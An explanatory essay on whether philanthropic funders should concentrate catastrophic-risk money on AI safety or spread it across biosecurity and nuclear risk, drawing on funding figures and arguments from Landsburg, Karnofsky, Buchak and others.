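# Should safety research funders concentrate on AI or diversify across catastrophic risks?

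## The funding choice and the money involved

Foundations and wealthy donors who want to prevent global catastrophes choose mainly among AI safety (research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm), biosecurity (preventing and containing pandemics, especially engineered ones) and nuclear risk (making nuclear war less likely or less deadly). Several of the biggest funders in this area now give AI safety by far the largest share of their money. Funders and their advisers disagree about whether it should get nearly all of it.

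Funders face this question each time they set a budget. A foundation with another $100 million to commit, for example, can put it all into AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear risk, or split it. Someone can believe that AI is the greatest danger and still think the next $100 million would do more good against pandemics, because AI safety already gets so much funding.

### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would count, even if every country recovered within a generation. An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A pandemic would qualify only if it left no survivors or so few that they could never rebuild.

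How far the two categories overlap depends on how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his working assumption for nuclear war in the comments under Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), a summary of conversations with people in the effective altruism (EA) movement. He took collapse to be about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. One collapse in ten is then permanent, so including collapse roughly doubles the existential risk from direct extinction alone. A funder who cares about global catastrophes will count all ten collapses, while one who cares only about existential risk will give little weight to the nine from which civilisation recovers.

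Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar given to a field, as opposed to the average dollar. Suppose a field's first $10 million buys a system that detects new viruses in sewage, and the next $10 million would buy a second system covering the same cities. The next dollar would probably add little, even though the average dollar so far has done a lot of good. Some funders build this idea into their procedures. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, each evaluator estimates how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant, and the fund uses those estimates to work out its grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*).

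Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, applies the same idea across whole fields. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a rule of equalising marginal returns, under which money should move to the funds where an extra dollar does more good, until it does about as much good in any of them. A funder following that rule can end up with a mixed portfolio without valuing variety for its own sake. But the chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that many of the organisation's best grants were far better than its marginal ones, and that they existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped to build an organisation. He therefore wants staff to spend less of their attention on marginal trade-offs as budgets grow.

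Neglectedness means how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. If two diseases each kill 100,000 people a year, and research on one gets $1 billion while research on the other gets $5 million, the second is more neglected. Berger applied this reasoning to American democracy in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said Coefficient spends money on keeping the United States flourishing, but doesn't spend more partly because the problem is "not as neglected". Neglectedness is only a clue to marginal value, because a field can also be short of money when nobody has found anything useful to buy.

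The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, including what other funders would have paid for. If a foundation gives $2 million to a laboratory that Coefficient was about to fund, the research would have gone ahead without the gift, so the gift's effect is whatever Coefficient does with the $2 million it has saved. The same reasoning applies to donor advisers and research groups, who try to influence how others spend their money. The forum writer abrahamrowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that, for these groups, what the money would otherwise have funded often matters more than the overall quality of its new use. Redirecting a donation from a new sports stadium may achieve more than redirecting one from an excellent malaria charity, even if the money ends up in the same place.

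### What Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The spending figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), and the ratios are calculated from them.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio |
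|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (projection for the full year) | over $150 million (year to date) | 6.7 to 1 |

The last ratio is not comparable to the other two because it divides a full-year projection for AI by a part-year total for biosecurity. If the $150 million covers roughly January to August and the same pace continued until December, biosecurity would reach about $225 million and the ratio would fall to about 4.4 to 1. The figures are therefore not good evidence that Coefficient has shifted further towards AI and away from biosecurity since 2024. Both programmes roughly doubled in 2025 and have grown quickly since.

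The ratios also depend on which spending each column includes. The AI column covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and setting up organisations for them to work in). Technical safety research alone came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the chief executive's letter. If the AI column included only that research, the 2025 ratio would be about 2.4 to 1.

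The biosecurity column also includes work on risks that involve AI. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, one reason it gave was that AI could make it easier for people to obtain new biological weapons. These accounts count a grant to prevent an AI-assisted pathogen attack as biosecurity, but another funder might well classify it under AI.

Another $100 million would increase Coefficient's AI safety giving for 2026 by at most a tenth, since it committed $352 million in August alone. The same amount would increase its biosecurity total for the year up to September by up to two-thirds. That whole total is about the size of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. In nuclear security, $100 million would be several times the roughly $30 million that Todd thought all of philanthropy was giving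 in 2024. These comparisons don't show where the money would do the most good, because even a tenfold increase in a field's budget does little good if the field cannot use it.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Todd said two years earlier that when grantmakers are stretched, small grants in an unfamiliar area take up time that could go into much larger grants elsewhere. A big funder might therefore leave nuclear risk alone without having concluded that a dollar does less good there.

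### The other funders

Figures for the other AI safety funders are much rougher. Those below date from August 2026 and are based on public statements, grant lists and, in one case, a job advertisement. "Extrapolated" marks a 2026 figure that an outside compiler projected from partial information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Extrapolated: growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
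| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Extrapolated from grants announced and the total planned for all programmes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of the funder's stated range, $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Estimate from before its first round of grants |
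| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Extrapolated: one programme's total is unpublished |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Extrapolated: the first half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million | The funder's stated plan |

Two smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gives perhaps $10 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives perhaps $3 million. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, has since made its first round of funding decisions.

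The two largest rows need the most caution. Longview mainly advises rich clients on grants, so its figure describes money it directs more than money it owns. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, funds more than AI safety in the usual sense. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, under a programme with four parts: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Some of the foundation's $250 million should therefore count as biosecurity funding, but nobody outside the foundation can yet say how much.

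Subject to those warnings, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the AI safety money from the funders in the table in 2025, and its projected $1 billion would be about 56% of the total for 2026. Some money is counted twice because one funder sometimes gives to another. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for $600 million of the $780 million projected from the other funders in 2026, and both figures are extrapolations. Coefficient's share has probably fallen, but any estimate of how much is close to guesswork. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the major donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so the new money may be less independent than the number of funders suggests.

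### Checking one fund's split by cause

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes most of its recommendations by grantee. Its 2025 announcement gives a total of $34.33 million and groups the recommendations by three panels of evaluators (the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks), not by cause. Outsiders can estimate the split by cause, but they have to classify the grantees themselves.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) divides the funding for all 89 organisations by cause. Because many of them do more than one kind of work, it calculates a minimum for each cause (counting only organisations that clearly belong there) and a maximum (counting every organisation that might), then averages the two. AI gets about $29.4 million, or 86% of the total, within a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Biosecurity gets about $2.6 million, or 7%. Other catastrophic risks get about $161,000, and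 the remaining $2.1 million or so goes to causes such as longevity and forecasting.

The fund's list supports the biosecurity figure. The fund recommends $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio. Together, these grants equal the minimum in the classification. A further $60,000 for Panoplia Laboratories adds little to that total. The fund also recommends $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter.

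About $9.7 million of the total on the list is in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. Neither of the two large biosecurity grants is a matching pledge, so if many AI groups failed to find matching donors, the AI share of the money actually paid would be slightly below 86%, though still the large majority. The $35 million in the table of AI safety funders is the fund's total for all causes.

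### Share, sum and spread

People who say that AI is "taking over" catastrophic risk funding may mean the share of money that goes to AI or the dollars left for other risks. These can move in different directions. At Coefficient, AI made up about 85% of combined AI and biosecurity giving in both 2024 and 2025, but the dollars for biosecurity more than doubled, so a biosecurity researcher looking for a grant was better off in the second year.

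The Survival and Flourishing Fund may also be giving less money than it once did to risks other than AI. The 2025 classification describes earlier rounds as more varied, with a larger place for nuclear risk and general disaster resilience, but this is an impression, and the classification has no equally careful count for those years.

Evidence for the field as a whole is patchier still. In the discussion of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, the compiler made a quick count of Open Philanthropy's grants over about five years and found that funding for AI had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. A reader objected that ALLFED had cut back heavily and that two research groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had shrunk. The compiler replied that the count left out other funders, including the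 Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The count and the reported cutbacks could both be right, because one large funder can hold its total steady while particular organisations lose the smaller donors they relied on.

A funder can diversify its own giving without diversifying the whole field's spending on catastrophic risks. Coefficient is quite diversified, with AI safety taking about a third of its giving in 2025 and roughly half in 2026, but much of the rest goes to causes unrelated to global catastrophes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts Coefficient's commitments to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. That money diversifies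 Coefficient's giving but does not increase funding for biosecurity or nuclear risk.

A funder can also make the field more diverse by concentrating, as a foundation that funds only biosecurity does. Todd suggested that medium-sized donors might specialise in nuclear security for this sort of reason. Any count of the field's funding should also include governments. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, more than Coefficient gave to all of biosecurity in 2025. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, but no cash.

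A funder who wants to change the field's balance also has to allow for how other funders will react. Todd thought that $1 billion in a new, independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy would probably adjust its grants to what the new foundation was expected to fund, so the foundation would end up paying for work that already had a backer. Todd agreed that some of this would happen. Suppose a foundation gives $100 million to biosecurity, and Coefficient responds by moving $60 million from biosecurity to AI safety. The net effect is $40 million more for biosecurity and $60 million more for AI safety.

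## The case for putting most money into AI safety

People who want most catastrophic risk money to go to AI safety usually rely on four premises. They think that AI is the largest of the risks, that transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) may arrive within years, that far less effort goes into safety than into making AI more capable, and that how AI turns out will largely determine what happens with the other risks. A funder may accept only some of these premises, and how much of its budget should go to AI depends a lot on which ones it accepts.

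### The four premises

*Longtermists should work on AI* (Campos and Ace, 2022) sets out Campos's view that no other cause has so much to lose and so much to gain. The post is career advice for longtermists (people who think most of what matters morally lies in the far future), but its reasoning also applies to funding. It argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than humans) could kill everyone, while one that shared human aims could speed up the growth of wealth, knowledge and happiness. Even a small early gain in growth would compound over a very long future.

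Campos also argues that the other risks are smaller than they look. Ord estimates that AI is about three times as likely as biology to cause extinction, but Campos thinks this greatly overestimates the biological risk. Campos believes about 1,000 survivors could restart the species, so a pandemic would have to kill practically everyone to cause extinction. Campos also expects metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to catch pathogens that spread unnoticed, though somebody would have to pay for that biosecurity work. A commenter objected that some nuclear wars and bioweapons could cause extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe would still change when and how people build advanced AI. Campos concedes that the argument could fail if recovery requires more than 1% of the world's population to survive, or if a collapse would probably be permanent. The argument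 is also weak for a funder who cares about global catastrophes as well as extinction.

The premise about timing comes largely from people close to the technology. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, reports that many employees of the leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over AI research entirely within a year or two. Short timelines make AI work more urgent and leave less time for another catastrophe to happen first. Suppose a pandemic bad enough to wreck civilisation has a 0.5% chance each year. The chance that it comes before transformative AI is about 2.5% if that is five years away and about 22% if it is fifty.

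*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that investors don't put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and private companies don't race to build bigger nuclear weapons. Companies do race to build more capable AI, which makes them richer until it crosses some unknown threshold and, on this view, kills everyone. By comparison, Coefficient and the other main funders are on course to give AI safety roughly $1.8 billion in 2026.

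This is a good reason to think the risk will grow unless someone acts. It is a weaker reason to prefer AI safety to biosecurity, since biosecurity gets only a fraction of AI safety's philanthropic money. The huge effort to build AI could even make safety grants less effective, if companies build dangerous systems faster than researchers learn to control them.

The remaining premise is that AI's arrival will reduce the value of other work. If AI kills everyone in 2032, a vaccine stockpile meant for 2045 achieves nothing. If AI goes well, it may stop pandemics more cheaply than any stockpile could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 50% chance that it makes pandemics easy to stop, and a 40% chance that it does neither. Pandemic work that pays off before AI arrives keeps its full value, but work that pays off afterward keeps only 40%. It loses 50% because AI may make pandemics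 easy to stop, and only 10% because AI may kill everyone.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if superintelligent AI could reduce most other risks, delaying it would leave the world exposed to them for longer, especially to those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delay therefore tends to lower total risk only when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined. A funder who expects AI to solve pandemics has to consider this longer exposure when funding work that slows AI down.

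### Coefficient Giving's reasons for urgency

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving explained why it was giving more and deciding faster, and the first reason it gave was shorter AI timelines. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, who leads its work on both AI and biosecurity, had shortened her own estimates because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and her daily use of AI. She is uncertain about these projections and thinks most of the AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

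The second reason is that Coefficient expects a lot of new money. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed they would pay out 10% a year. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). The $40 billion covers all philanthropy, so AI safety will get only part of it.

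Organisations can't absorb that much new money as soon as it arrives. They need time to hire, plan and expand, so Coefficient believes that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. For example, a ten-person research group that already has a grant can train its first managers in 2027 and be ready to hire forty more people when new donors arrive in 2028. A group that gets its first grant in 2028 still has to find managers, however much the donors offer. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) makes a similar case for small early grants, and cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field grows large enough in time.

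The argument about calendar time is a reason to give sooner to any cause, and it gives little reason to favour AI unless timelines are short. Coefficient scaled up biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare in the same year, and Reid justified the new malaria money in much the same way, saying that more funders are coming and that grantees take time to grow. AI differs because it may have a deadline. A malaria programme that expands two years late still saves lives from then on, but safety research may be of little use if it comes after companies have built the systems it was supposed to make safe.

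Early money also helps only if someone is available to grant it. Coefficient says in a recruitment post that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that when it hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

### Landsburg's one-charity argument

Small donors have a separate argument for concentrating that is unrelated to AI. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all*, a 1997 column for Slate, that people who care only about those they help should give everything to a single cause.

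The mathematics is short. Suppose three causes have budgets x, y and z, and the good they do together is U(x, y, z). A donor divides a fixed sum among them in gifts of Δx, Δy and Δz. If the gifts are small compared with the budgets, the extra good is approximately

ΔU ≈ (∂U/∂x)·Δx + (∂U/∂y)·Δy + (∂U/∂z)·Δz

A donor whose gifts are too small to change the marginal value of a dollar to any cause does the most good by giving everything to the cause where that value is highest. This is because the donor's last dollar does as much good there as the first.

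Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI safety receives $1.8 billion a year and biosecurity $300 million, that the next dollar to AI safety does 10% more good than the next dollar to biosecurity, and that each doubling of a field's budget halves the value of its next dollar. A $1,000 gift to AI safety would lower the value of the next dollar there by less than one part in a million, so the donor's last dollar would still do almost exactly 10% more good there than in biosecurity. Splitting the gift would therefore do less good than giving it all to AI safety.

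A funder with $1 billion does best by giving about $892 million to AI safety and $108 million to biosecurity. The first $180 million all goes to AI safety, which makes that field 10% larger and eliminates its lead over biosecurity in marginal returns. The funder then splits the rest to keep marginal returns equal. A foundation with $100 million would still give everything to AI safety, because it runs out of money before the lead disappears. If the lead were only 2%, the foundation would start giving to biosecurity too after its first $36 million.

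The exception to giving to a single cause is a donor who is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, because only such a donor can turn the world's most important cause into the second most important (Econlib, 2008). *On not diversifying charity* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that splitting is unlikely to be worthwhile unless one donor supplies more than a third of a charity's donations. If the same rule works for whole fields, Coefficient is well above that threshold, since it supplies more than half of the money from the main AI safety funders.

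Uncertainty about which charity works doesn't justify splitting a small donation. In an example from the same post, Charity A saves one life per $1,000 and has $10 million, Charity B saves 0.9 lives per $1,000 and has $5 million, and either might be a fraud. A donor with $100 should give all of it to Charity B if Charity A already has too large a share of total funding, and all of it to Charity A otherwise. Splitting makes sense mainly for donors who want to be sure that they personally did some good.

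JKM (2022), in *Against philanthropic diversification*, uses a coin toss from a paper by Hilary Greaves and colleagues to show how wanting a guaranteed effect of their own can lead donors to a worse choice. With no gift, the world gets 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. A gift to one charity raises those totals to 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while a gift to another raises them to 11 and 21. The second gift is plainly better for the world, because it offers an even chance of 11 or 21 rather than of 10 or 20. Yet these donors might choose the first, because it always adds exactly 10 while the second might add only 1.

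The argument is weaker when many donors follow the same advice at once. If 200,000 people each give $1,000 to AI safety, they move $200 million, enough to eliminate the 10% lead in the example. They can avoid this without each splitting their gifts. Some can give everything to AI and others everything to biosecurity, as long as they can see where the money has already gone.

Landsburg's reasoning also leaves open which cause a donor should pick. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, chose AI policy because he ranks AI misalignment (AI pursuing aims that people did not intend) as the biggest existential risk. JKM prefers AI alignment to work on engineered pathogens partly because it looks valuable under several moral views. But a donor who thinks the big funders have already paid for the best AI projects could follow Landsburg's reasoning and give every dollar to biosecurity.

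### From the largest share to nearly everything

A large funder has to ask how big AI's advantage must be. It can make a rough estimate from the same invented budgets by assuming that the value of the next dollar in each field is the size of the risk divided by the field's budget. This treats the two risks as equally easy to reduce, which nobody has established.

| What the funder believes | AI risk relative to biological risk | How it divides a new $1 billion |
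|---|---|---|
| AI is three times as large a risk | 3 to 1 | $525 million to AI, $475 million to biosecurity |
| The same, and AI will soon cut the value of pandemic work to 40% | 7.5 to 1 | $935 million to AI, $65 million to biosecurity |
| AI is twenty times as large a risk | 20 to 1 | Everything to AI |

In the first row, AI gets only a slightly larger share, and the first $300 million goes to biosecurity, because AI is three times the risk but already has six times the money. The size premise alone can therefore justify giving AI the largest share, but not nearly everything. Giving it nearly everything requires either a much bigger gap between the risks, about nine to one on these numbers, or short timelines together with the belief that AI will solve the other problems or make them moot. The premise about capabilities spending changes the table only if it also shows that a safety dollar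 does more good.

The 20-to-1 figure comes from Campos, who defended the claim that 95% of longtermists should work on AI. Campos put the risk from AI at 10% or more and accepted, for argument's sake, a commenter's suggestion that one collapse in ten would be permanent. A 5% chance of a biological collapse then counts as a 0.5% existential risk, a twentieth of the risk from AI. Campos said the 95% assumed linear returns for the first few thousand people, but with linear returns everyone should work on the larger risk, however small the difference. If returns diminish as they do in the table, people should instead be split in proportion to the risks.

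People who make this case often don't take it to the extreme. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the chance of an AI catastrophe very high but still says that other issues should not be ignored. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* calls AI safety possibly the most important problem of our time, yet Coefficient turns down some AI work that it expects to do good. When a commenter on the recruitment post named five AI safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, a Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups could put more money to good use, but not with high enough returns to meet Coefficient's bar.

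## The case for spreading money across several risks

A funder who thinks AI is the largest catastrophic risk may still pay for work on pandemics and nuclear war. One common reason is that returns diminish, so the best biosecurity grants can do more good than the weakest AI grants. Funders also spread money because they are unsure which values to act on, because they dislike putting all their money into one cause, or because they distrust the models that rank one risk above another. Not all of these reasons apply to a choice between AI and biosecurity.

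### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Holden Karnofsky explained why Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, divides its money. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or how to reason when both are uncertain. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several worldviews, then spending each share as well as possible by that worldview's own standards.

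Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, began with the case against spreading money. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's figures implied that campaigns against cages gave hens the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent each. A donor who values a hen's year as much as a human's will think the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and a donor who thinks hens don't matter will think they do none. The two are therefore unlikely to do similar amounts of good per dollar. If one worldview might be 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right gives it the highest expected value (the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability).

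Karnofsky's case for spreading money across worldviews requires that the funder be deeply unsure which worldview is best and that returns diminish steeply within each. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to give and ten worldviews to choose from, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Giving one sum to each produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best produces only 10, because ten times the money doubles the original 5. On these numbers, giving everything to the best worldview is better only if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and he does not recommend diversifying to someone who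 gives $100,000 a year or is highly confident in one cause.

He also argues from fairness. People with different values who did not know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did should fund everyone's most important causes up to a point. By his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much for their own favourite cause, and the others would gain a great deal. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree in advance to share the winnings.

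Deciding how to divide the money has proved harder than justifying the decision to divide it. In an early 2018 update, Open Philanthropy expected to put at least 50% of its available capital into "long-termist" buckets and about 10% into "straightforward charity" (GiveWell's recommendations). Staff would estimate how much weight each worldview deserved, discuss their differences and adjust for practical benefits, and the donors would make the final decision. A bucket could also get more money when it had unusually good opportunities by its own standards.

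Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a restatement from late 2025, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The organisation generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. It now defends diversifying mainly on grounds of moral philosophy, arguing that some values can't be measured on a common scale. It concedes that funders who knew which worldview was best should put all their money into it.

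### The objection from expected value

A funder who is sure of its credences (the probabilities it assigns to different worldviews) seems not to need a separate budget for each worldview. It can multiply the good each grant would do under each worldview by its credence in that worldview, add up the results, and fund the grant with the highest total. As additional grants to one cause do less good, the funder will move money to other causes by the same calculation. A commenter on Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, suggests that this would produce a more principled spread than worldview diversification does today.

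But the calculation needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken's life counts for 1% of a human's and that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens beats helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. Even if the funder caps that number at a million, a person is worth about 500,000 chickens on average, so helping the 1,000 people is now far better, although the funder's credences haven't changed. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update used this problem to argue that some worldviews may be impossible to compare.

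Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher, defends the buckets for a different reason. He accepts that maximising may be right for an ideal agent, but thinks people are too prone to error to put all their money in one place on the basis of a calculation. Giving each worldview a share of the money in proportion to its credibility limits the waste from a mistaken worldview to that share.

### Choosing within the catastrophic risk bucket

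These arguments support splitting money between catastrophic risks and global health much more strongly than splitting it between AI and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving places AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk under the same global catastrophic risk worldview. The 2018 update likewise listed biosecurity as something a long-termist bucket might fund to meet its goals. A manager of that bucket who believed AI grants were better at every level of funding could spend all of it on AI and still follow the policy.

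Grants to reduce different catastrophic risks can mostly be compared in the same units. A grant against engineered pandemics and one against AI takeover can both be measured in lives saved or in percentage points of extinction risk reduced. People who disagree about these grants often share the same values but make different predictions, and a funder can average those predictions.

Splitting money in proportion to credence can do less good than concentrating it. Suppose a funder is 60% confident that transformative AI is near. If it is near, $1 million does 3 units of good in AI safety and 1 in biosecurity. If it is not, the same money does 1 unit in AI safety and 2 in biosecurity. On average, $1 million does 2.2 units of good in AI safety and 1.4 in biosecurity. A funder that splits $100 million 60–40 to match its credences will therefore do 188 units of good on average, about 15% less than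 the 220 it would do by giving everything to AI safety. Diminishing returns might justify giving the $40 million to biosecurity, but a 40% credence that transformative AI is not near does not justify it on its own.

Some disagreements within the bucket are about values. A funder may be unsure whether to care almost only about extinction or also about any disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people. It could reserve part of the bucket for the broader concern, and more of that money would probably go to pandemics and nuclear war. Chappell, answering a reader, suggests creating a new bucket only where a deeper principle is at stake and letting causes compete within it. This disagreement about values might qualify, but one about AI timelines would not.

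Some of the practical benefits of spreading money across causes are weaker when the causes are all catastrophic risks. Karnofsky hoped that a funder backing ten long shots would eventually see one succeed, or learn from seeing none succeed that it was choosing badly. Adding a second catastrophic risk does little to provide that feedback, because a funder learns about as little from a pandemic that never happens as from an AI disaster that never happens. He expected clearer feedback from causes such as criminal justice reform.

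Option value (the benefit of being able to change course later) applies better here. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, Tuna recalls that she and Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, before she fully felt its urgency. Had they waited, they would have had to find staff and grantees in a field they barely knew. A funder that is now convinced about AI could keep a biosecurity team for the same reason. But keeping this option can cost little. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that one full-time specialist, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, brought a huge benefit, and that further staff generally added much less. Option value is therefore a better argument for keeping a small, competent programme than for giving biosecurity a third of the budget.

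### Buchak's argument from risk

Landsburg assumes that donors should maximise expected value when he advises them to give to a single charity. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Lara Buchak (2023) questions that assumption. She argues that a donor who wants only to do good may reasonably be risk-averse, preferring a safer option to a gamble of equal or somewhat higher expected value.

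Her rule starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the possible outcomes, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the score is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse donor uses a function that shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, such as r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

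Suppose a funder can put its whole budget into one project with a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good, or split it between two independent projects that each have a 50% chance of doing 50. Both options have an expected value of 50 units. If each gain is weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that much good, the single project scores 0.5² × 100 = 25. Splitting the budget gives a 75% chance of at least 50 units and a 25% chance of 100, so it scores 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25.

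| How the funder bets | Possible results | Expected value | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 0 or 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Two that succeed or fail together | 0 or 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Two independent projects | 0, 50 or 100 | 50 | 31.25 |
| Two of which exactly one succeeds | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gain comes entirely from the projects failing at different times, and it can be large enough to justify funding a worse project. If the two projects are independent, the funder in this example would still prefer an even split when the second does only 34 units of good if it succeeds, about a third less than the first.

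Ambiguity aversion, a preference for choices whose probabilities are known, can have a similar effect. Buchak models it by calculating the expected value under every probability the donor considers possible, then giving more weight to the lowest result than to the highest. Suppose each $100 does 2 units of good at an effective charity and 1 unit otherwise. A donor with $200 knows that one of two charities has a 25% chance of being effective and the other has a 75% chance, but not which is which. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units, while splitting the money equally has an expected value of 3. A donor who gives the lower figure three-quarters of the weight values giving to one charity at 2.75, and so prefers to split. If both charities could have a 25% chance at once, splitting could also have an expected value of only 2.5, so it would not protect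 the donor from the lowest result.

AI safety and biosecurity fit this pattern only where the same unknown fact helps one and hurts the other. The arrival date of transformative AI may be such a fact, since a vaccine stockpile for the 2040s is worth more if that date is far off. But doubts about whether alignment research works have little to do with doubts about whether governments will maintain stockpiles, and splitting the money does nothing to reduce the ambiguity from these doubts.

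Buchak also gives cases in which risk-averse donors should not split their donations. If other people already give Charity A at least $200 more than Charity B, a donor with $200 should give it all to B, because the aim is to hedge everyone's combined giving. AI safety gets several times as much philanthropic money as biosecurity, so a small donor persuaded by her argument might give only to biosecurity.

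### Snowden's reply

James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that risk aversion should not affect choices about other people's welfare. People may avoid risk in their own lives, but a donor should maximise the expected welfare of those the money helps. He accepts that there can be good reasons other than risk aversion to split donations, and thinks the most persuasive apply to large grantmakers. In his 2015 paper on risk aversion and altruistic giving, he allows that donors who would lose heart after a failure may reasonably avoid risk for a while so that they keep giving.

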